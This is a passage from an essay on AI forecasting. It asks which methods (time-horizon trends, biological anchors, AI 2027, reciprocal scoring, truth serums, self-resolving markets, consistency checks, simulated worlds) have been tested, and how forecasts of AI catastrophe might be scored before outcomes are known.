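The other problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Early growth in time horizons may have made AI progress look faster than it was.

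Even if the trend in time horizons continues as expected, a forecaster still has to infer from AI's performance on long software tasks that it can do people's jobs. METR itself gives reasons for caution about this. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The times it records for humans are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

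Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal research work. At 80% success, benchmarks imply time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag benchmarks by five doublings, or about a year and a half at the latest rate, and a forecaster could allow for the delay. But Naam finds that the gap has been growing, in which case the benchmark trend overstates the speed of progress on real work as well as its current level.

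The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, has had to guess what time horizon AI would need to do so. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know, and that perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo lowered his own figure from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). He estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months, and at that rate the change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. So the forecast depends on one person's impression of a new model as well as on a measured trend.

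### Biological anchors

In 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, Cotra wrote a report on when AI might transform the economy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI by comparing it with biological "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs over a childhood or the computation evolution needed to produce the human brain. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, given trends in hardware prices, company spending and the efficiency of algorithms. Her central estimate was around 2050.

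It is too early to score that date, but many people now think it was far too late. A discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten considers two explanations. The first is that the error came from a single input, Cotra's figure for how fast algorithms were improving, which was too low. She took it from the only study then available and rounded it down, but rounding it up would still have given much too late a date.

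An invented example shows how much such an input can matter. Suppose a forecaster assumes that the computation needed for a given result halves every 30 months, when it actually halves every eight months. Over ten years, the forecaster expects a 16-fold improvement, but the real one is about 33,000-fold. Even if the rest of the model is correct, the forecaster will expect ten years of gains to take more than 37 years.

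The second explanation is that Cotra was under social pressure to reach a respectable date, and would have changed other inputs if this one had been higher. One commenter suspects this because she later revised her estimate in the direction opinion was moving, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than events. Another replies that she had little freedom to choose the figure for algorithms. The first commenter answers that her revision made about five changes to the model, none of them simply a higher figure for algorithms, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date.

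The evidence for social pressure is weak, since people often change their minds together because they have all noticed the same thing. But social pressure could easily influence a model with many inputs that nobody can measure. If Cotra changed her mind because of something she noticed, her inputs were false, and if she changed it because of social pressure, her method wasn't fixed in advance.

The step from biology to AI would be untested even if every other input had been perfect. Testing it would require several cases in which people built an AI as capable as some animal or person and could compare the computation it took with the estimate from biology. No such cases exist yet for human-level general intelligence.

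### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the end of 2027. It also contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the ones about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

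The average combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software skills, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It actually rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Grouping is defensible because several predictions about one subject can rise or fall together. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering figure, but they were grading their own work, and nobody had fixed the grading rule before the results came in.

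For time horizons, an error in a published graph made a large difference. The real trend moved at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace shown by the incorrect curve on the graph. Someone who took the forecast from the graph would have failed the condition of correct use without knowing it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if the pace stayed at 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations assume that the pace of measures like revenue and test scores in 2025 shows how fast AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence. The grades can't support this assumption, because none of those later steps happened in 2025.

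METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon provided new evidence, based on unusually deep access to the company. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure.

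In August, their own model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, even with its most aggressive settings. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They based this forecast on several new extrapolations, with central dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and on only those runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate. Those runs gave February 2027.

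That may be a sensible response to a surprise, but none of these methods has passed a test of its own. Matching the old model to the November figure guarantees that it fits that figure, so the fit is no evidence that the model will be right about 2027. Outsiders also can't fully check the main input, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

An early date for automated AI research would also not settle what happens afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the first claim but only moderately support the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating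 AI research right now*, calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but whether it will compound is untested.

The table sets out what people have been able to test in each case.

| Method | Tested so far | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cost trends | Costs of dozens of technologies, up to 20 years ahead | Whether AI abilities behave like costs |
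| Time-horizon trend | Growth on software tasks since March 2025 | Whether long time horizons lead to general intelligence |
| Biological anchors | Some inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress | Whether comparisons with biology show what general intelligence requires |
| *AI 2027* | Predictions about 2025, and the speed-up of research by late 2026 | Whether automated research leads to superintelligence |

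None of these tests covers the step from general intelligence to catastrophe. A forecaster who uses one of the methods to argue for a 10% risk needs another source for the chance of catastrophe given general intelligence.

### How a successful test can mislead

A method may pass a hindcast because it used information from after the date of the simulated forecast, a problem called leakage. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond say their basic results don't depend much on which data they include, but their error formula strictly applies only to technologies that turned out to improve, and people forecasting a new technology don't yet know whether it will.

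Revised data can also leak later information into a hindcast. If a hindcast of AI use at work started from the economists' revised figure, the method would have better information than the LEAP panel had. Similarly, a "2023 forecast" of time horizons would rely on a measure that METR invented in 2025.

Leakage is an especially serious problem for forecasting systems, because their training data may include the answers. Suppose a system would average a Brier score of 0.20 on questions it has never seen, but has memorized the answers to 20 of 100 past questions. Its average on those 100 will be 0.16, which makes it look much better than it is. Limiting its searches to articles from before the cut-off date doesn't fully solve this, since websites update old pages. The safest test is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

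Choosing a method after seeing the data has a similar effect. If someone tries 20 worthless methods, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. People who publish only the method that passed may not mean to deceive anyone, and may not have counted the failures. As with lucky forecasters, the solution is to test the method on fresh data, but that is difficult with AI because there are only a few years of data and everyone has already seen them.

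The future may also stop resembling the test period, and a hindcast can't show whether or how it will. Farmer and Lafond's error estimates include past changes of trend, but only at the size and frequency seen in those 53 technologies. People did nearly all AI research for most of the period that METR's trend covers. If AI now does a growing share of it, the process that produced the trend has changed, and success in the earlier period is weaker evidence about the later one. Progress could also slow, for example if investors lost confidence and companies stopped building chip factories.

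### Is a partly tested method better than intuition?

Defenders of these methods can reply that the alternative is worse. Everyone who plans for the future of AI relies on some forecast, and people who reject the time-horizon trend usually rely instead on an untested feeling about how fast AI is progressing. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat a rule that extended the trend. Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit that METR's trend has flaws, but they considered it the best single piece of evidence about automated coding.

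One contributor to the Astral Codex Ten discussion adds that people who predict that a trend will end have a worse record than people who predict that it will continue, even though every trend ends eventually. Another argues that if AI progress is equally likely to fall behind the trend, match it, or exceed it, there is about a 66% chance of general intelligence within five to ten years. A sceptic answers that this leaves out the chance that current techniques can't produce general intelligence at all, which could add decades.

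The defenders are right about the parts that people have tested. Extending the trend is a better starting point than a hunch for predicting next year's time horizon, even if it's unclear which version of the trend to use. But the 66% depends on the assumption that staying on the trend leads to general intelligence. The sceptic doubts that assumption, and successful predictions of time horizons can't resolve that doubt, however many there are.

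In practice, long-range forecasters combine a tested method with intuition about everything the method leaves out. Suppose Rosa is 90% confident, on good evidence, that AI will reach a time horizon of one year by 2035. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, she also needs the chance that such an AI would amount to general intelligence and the chance that general intelligence would cause a catastrophe. Reasonable people might put the first of these between 20% and 90%, and the second between 1% and 50%. If there is no other route to catastrophe, multiplying the three probabilities gives a risk between about 0.2% and 40%. Making Rosa's 90% estimate perfectly accurate would hardly narrow that range.

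Splitting the forecast up is still useful. The minister can see that Rosa's 10% depends mostly on the second and third numbers, and a critic can accept the trend while disputing what follows from it. It also keeps Rosa from claiming that a tested method supports the whole forecast, since the method supports only the first number and the minister has only her judgement for the other two.

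## Can forecasts be scored before the outcome is known?

No track record or tested method supports Rosa's view of whether general intelligence would cause a catastrophe. Several researchers have tried to score such views before the outcome is known. Most of their schemes compare a forecast with what other people say or with the forecaster's own answers to related questions. One has the forecaster predict events in a simulated world, where the outcome is known as soon as the program has run.

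### Predicting another group's forecast

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and get near the truth can best match that median by working hard to get near the truth too.

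Whether forecasts can be scored before the outcome is known depends on what forecasters expect of one another. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

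A forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't has a reason to leave it out of their forecast. The proposed remedy is to use large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This works for a fact in an obscure article, but not for test results that only an AI company's staff have seen.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil. They told one group that prizes would depend on the outcomes, a second that prizes would depend on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure of error, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On another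 measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

The promise of a reciprocal score seems to motivate people about as well as that of an ordinary one. This doesn't show that people with high reciprocal scores are right about matters nobody can check, and all ten questions concerned a date less than four weeks away.

The second test, in August 2020, was closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies. Nobody can observe deaths under a policy that a government didn't adopt, so each team's median was the standard for judging the other team. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

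The teams also forecast total deaths, which people could check later. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and about 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The teams agreed about policies but still greatly underestimated deaths. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said their reports had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, though usually not by much.

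### Who predicted the others best?

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and experts would forecast. In an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar compares the 20% of each group who best predicted others' forecasts with the whole group. The table gives median estimates of the risk from AI by 2100, where a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years.

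| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters who predicted others best (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts who predicted others best (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the people who best predicted others' forecasts were much less worried about extinction, and that the same was true of other sources of risk. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, their lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar calls this link plausible but notes that there isn't enough evidence to establish it for long-range forecasts.

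There are reasons to doubt that forecasts can be scored before the outcome is known. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts together at length, so they may simply know one another's habits.

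People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants who were strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Someone who makes this assumption will score well at predicting others if their own view is typical and badly if it isn't, whether or not the view is right. This can't fully explain the scores, because the superforecasters who predicted others best gave lower risks than was typical for superforecasters.

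The tournament's other indicator is accuracy on short-run questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had resolved, the more accurate participants were no less worried than the rest. A minister would lower their estimate of the risk if they relied on reciprocal scores, but not if they relied on short-run accuracy. The institute plans to compare both indicators with accuracy on questions about 2030 and 2050.

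*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, recommends supplementing accuracy scores with measures of this kind. *The forecasting proficiency test* describes a more modest use, finding promising forecasters quickly, since it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses. That use seems safer because later results can show whether the chosen forecasters are accurate.

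### Answers that are more common than people expect

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method for scoring answers that nobody can verify. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the share that people typically predicted, so an answer scores well if it is more common than people expected. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

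Suppose researchers are asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. 30% answer "yes", and the typical prediction was that 20% would. Using natural logarithms, a "yes" answer scores 0.41 (the logarithm of 30/20) and a "no" answer scores −0.13 (the logarithm of 70/80).

The scheme encourages honesty because people's own opinions affect how common they think those opinions are. Someone who thinks "yes" will usually expect more people to say "yes" than someone who thinks "no" does. They will therefore expect the group to underestimate how many will say "yes", so they will expect an honest answer to score best. This reasoning depends on everyone starting with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed.

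Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the Bayesian truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. But an honest answer can be wrong, and the method would not have penalized a phrenologist for sincerely believing false claims.

The same idea can sometimes identify a well-informed minority. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. "No" is then more common than the group predicted, which is a sign that it is right.

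This depends on the minority knowing that most people are mistaken. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. In Prelec's scheme, their overestimates would raise the predicted share of the worried answer and so lower its score. The score couldn't show whether they were wrong about AI or only about their colleagues' views.

### Markets that pay by the last forecast

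Prediction markets usually pay participants once the outcome is known, but Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that never needs an outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, say 5%, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast is then used in place of the outcome, because the person who made it had the most information. Earlier participants are paid according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. The last few get a flat fee, since they might otherwise profit by misleading the last forecaster.

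Suppose Rosa raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. Under the market's logarithmic rule, she gains 0.085 if the final forecast is 25% and loses 0.037 if it is 10%.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each participant does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are perfectly rational, start from the same probabilities, and have evidence that is independent once the outcome is fixed. Forecasters of AI catastrophe start from very different probabilities and read the same papers, so the last two assumptions don't hold for them. In practice, Rosa's payment could depend on whether Yampolskiy or LeCun happened to forecast last.

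There have been few tests of such schemes, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe the results as mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market's accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders expected the real results to decide their payments. The same review compares a market that pays traders according to its own closing price to a bubble.

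### What will the other experts say?

Answers to questions about other people's opinions are easy to misread. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress in LEAP, its monthly survey. It asked panellists what percentage of them would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert said 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

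*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose a scenario. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share they expect is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%, but the most likely share is 10%. Either would be a reasonable answer to the survey's question, but neither matches the panellist's own probability of 30%. The average share would equal that probability if the panellist expected everyone to agree about what had happened, but otherwise the two usually differ.

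Critics also objected that a scenario can be the best match of three without being a good match. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's researchers, defended the question but agreed that the report should mention this. The institute then changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The question is more defensible than the first report of it. Panellists will choose a scenario after seeing what AI can do in 2030, so they will act as a jury on a vague question. In reciprocal scoring, by contrast, the people who set the standard know no more about the future than the forecasters scored against it.

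### Probabilities that can't all be right

Evaluators can also check a forecaster's answers against one another. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving by 2030 at 30%, and the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 20% if AGI does arrive by then. The chance of both is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. A catastrophe could also happen without AGI, so its overall chance must be at least 6%. If the forecaster separately puts that overall chance at 2%, the three answers can't all be right.

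Someone with these probabilities would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money:

- They would sell, for 2, a ticket that pays 100 if there is a catastrophe.
- They would buy, for 6, a ticket that pays 20 if AGI arrives.
- They would buy, for 20, a ticket that pays 100 if AGI arrives and there is a catastrophe, with a refund if AGI doesn't arrive.

Each price is fair by their own probabilities, but together the bets lose 104 if there is a catastrophe without AGI, and 4 otherwise.

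The check doesn't show which answer is wrong. The forecaster could make the answers consistent by raising the 2% to 6%, lowering the 30% to 10%, or lowering the 20% to just under 7%. Passing the check doesn't show much either, since with the 30% and 20% fixed, any overall chance from 6% to 76% is coherent. The dates also have to match. If the 20% covers catastrophes at any time after AGI arrives and the 2% covers only those before 2031, there may be no contradiction.

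A similar check applies to the 2022 tournament. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070 at 1%. These figures are consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is no more than about 22.5%. Medians can be inconsistent even if each forecaster's own answers are consistent, and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently, so this is mainly a reason to ask each superforecaster for their probability of AGI by 2070.

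Members of the public failed the simpler check of giving similar estimates when a question's format changes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. Estimates that change this much with the format provide almost no information about the risk. An institute employee thought that the tournament's participants were probably less affected.

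Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried ten kinds of consistency check on forecasting systems. Most of the systems answered 5,000 sets of related questions. They measured a system's inconsistency by how much a trader could be certain to win by betting against it, then compared this with the system's Brier score on questions that had resolved. The table shows some of the correlations. A high correlation means that more consistent systems were also more accurate.

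| Measure | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities fit together, as in the AGI example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison, results on the MMLU exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy, but the simplest check was not, and all ten together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam that involves no forecasting. Paleka and colleagues say that part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Someone who always answers 50% passes several of the checks but fails the conditional one, which would require a 25% probability (50% of 50%) that both events happen.

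They also built a program that adjusts a model's answers until they fit together better. The answers became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more accurate. Consistency therefore seems to be a sign of a good forecaster rather than something that makes a forecaster good. It will be a weaker sign once forecasters know about the checks, because a person who learns that their 2% is inconsistent with their other answers can change whichever number is easiest to change.

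### Replaying a simulated world

A minister also wants to know what effect a policy would have, and even coherent conditional forecasts may not show this. Karger and colleagues give the example of a law requiring masks. Governments may be most likely to pass one when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still expect more deaths with the law than without it. Similarly, a government might restrict AI because of a frightening accident, and the risk could then be higher in worlds with restrictions even if the restrictions reduce it.

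Nobody can see what would have happened under a policy that wasn't chosen. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gets around this by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game and answer questions about its future, and the program then continues the game. Alexander explains that evaluators can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the results.

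Suppose war breaks out in 300 of 1,000 Freeciv replays without an alliance and in 200 of 1,000 with one. The alliance lowers the chance of war by about ten percentage points, so a forecaster who predicted a two-point drop was wrong by about eight points. The replays also show that the true chance of war without the alliance is within about three points of 30%. Evaluators can therefore measure how far a forecast is from the true probability, which they can't do from a single outcome. They can also generate many rare events. They could show that a forecaster meets a fixed threshold of accuracy as well as that the forecaster beats rivals.

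Forecasting well in the game Freeciv would show expertise in Freeciv. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts should be different there. If the gap is the same, the game can show how much less to trust a forecaster's causal claims than their ordinary ones. A game is less helpful for AI catastrophe, because a simulation of one would need rules for how advanced AI behaves. Forecasters disagree about that behavior, so whoever wrote the rules would largely decide who scored well.

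### Can a whole field score well and be wrong?

Forecasts can agree with each other and be coherent but still be wrong. Most forecasters of AI have made the same large error of underestimating its progress. The superforecasters' 2.3% chance of an olympiad gold medal was coherent as long as they also gave a 97.7% chance of no gold medal.

Suppose one participant thought the chance was 50%. If the organisers had paid people for being close to the group, this person would have had to hide their opinion or lose money. Under the tournament's version, they could say 50%, predict that the others would say about 2%, and still get full marks. But they would have got the same marks if their own forecast had been 0.1%. Reciprocal scoring therefore either penalises a dissenter who is right or gives no evidence of whether they are right.

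Defenders of consistency checks can make the narrower claim that the checks expose some unreliable forecasts before the outcome is known. This seems correct, because if three probabilities are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, which is clear without waiting until 2050. A small mismatch may be noise, as when someone says 48% one day and 50% the next, but a gap between estimates of 2% and 6% for the risk of catastrophe is large enough to change policy.

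The case for scoring forecasts by their agreement with a group's is that group forecasts have a good record where outcomes are known. The tournament's median forecast, for example, was much more accurate than a typical participant's. Someone whose forecasts are close to a skilled group's will therefore probably be fairly accurate on most subjects. But this argument is only as good as the group's record on the subject in question. The group was mostly wrong in the same direction on AI progress, and it has no record on extinction.

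Evaluators could test whether these scores work for AI forecasts by calculating them now for questions that resolve in a few years, then checking whether the forecasters with better scores were more accurate. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, though the questions cover many subjects besides AI.

The minister can use one of these tools on Rosa today. Rosa puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Suppose she also gives general intelligence a 60% chance of arriving by 2050, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does. Those cases account for six percentage points of her total. The other four must come from the 40% of cases in which general intelligence doesn't arrive by then, so she must put the risk at 10% in those cases too. Her numbers imply that general intelligence makes no difference to the risk, and the minister can ask her whether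 she believes that.
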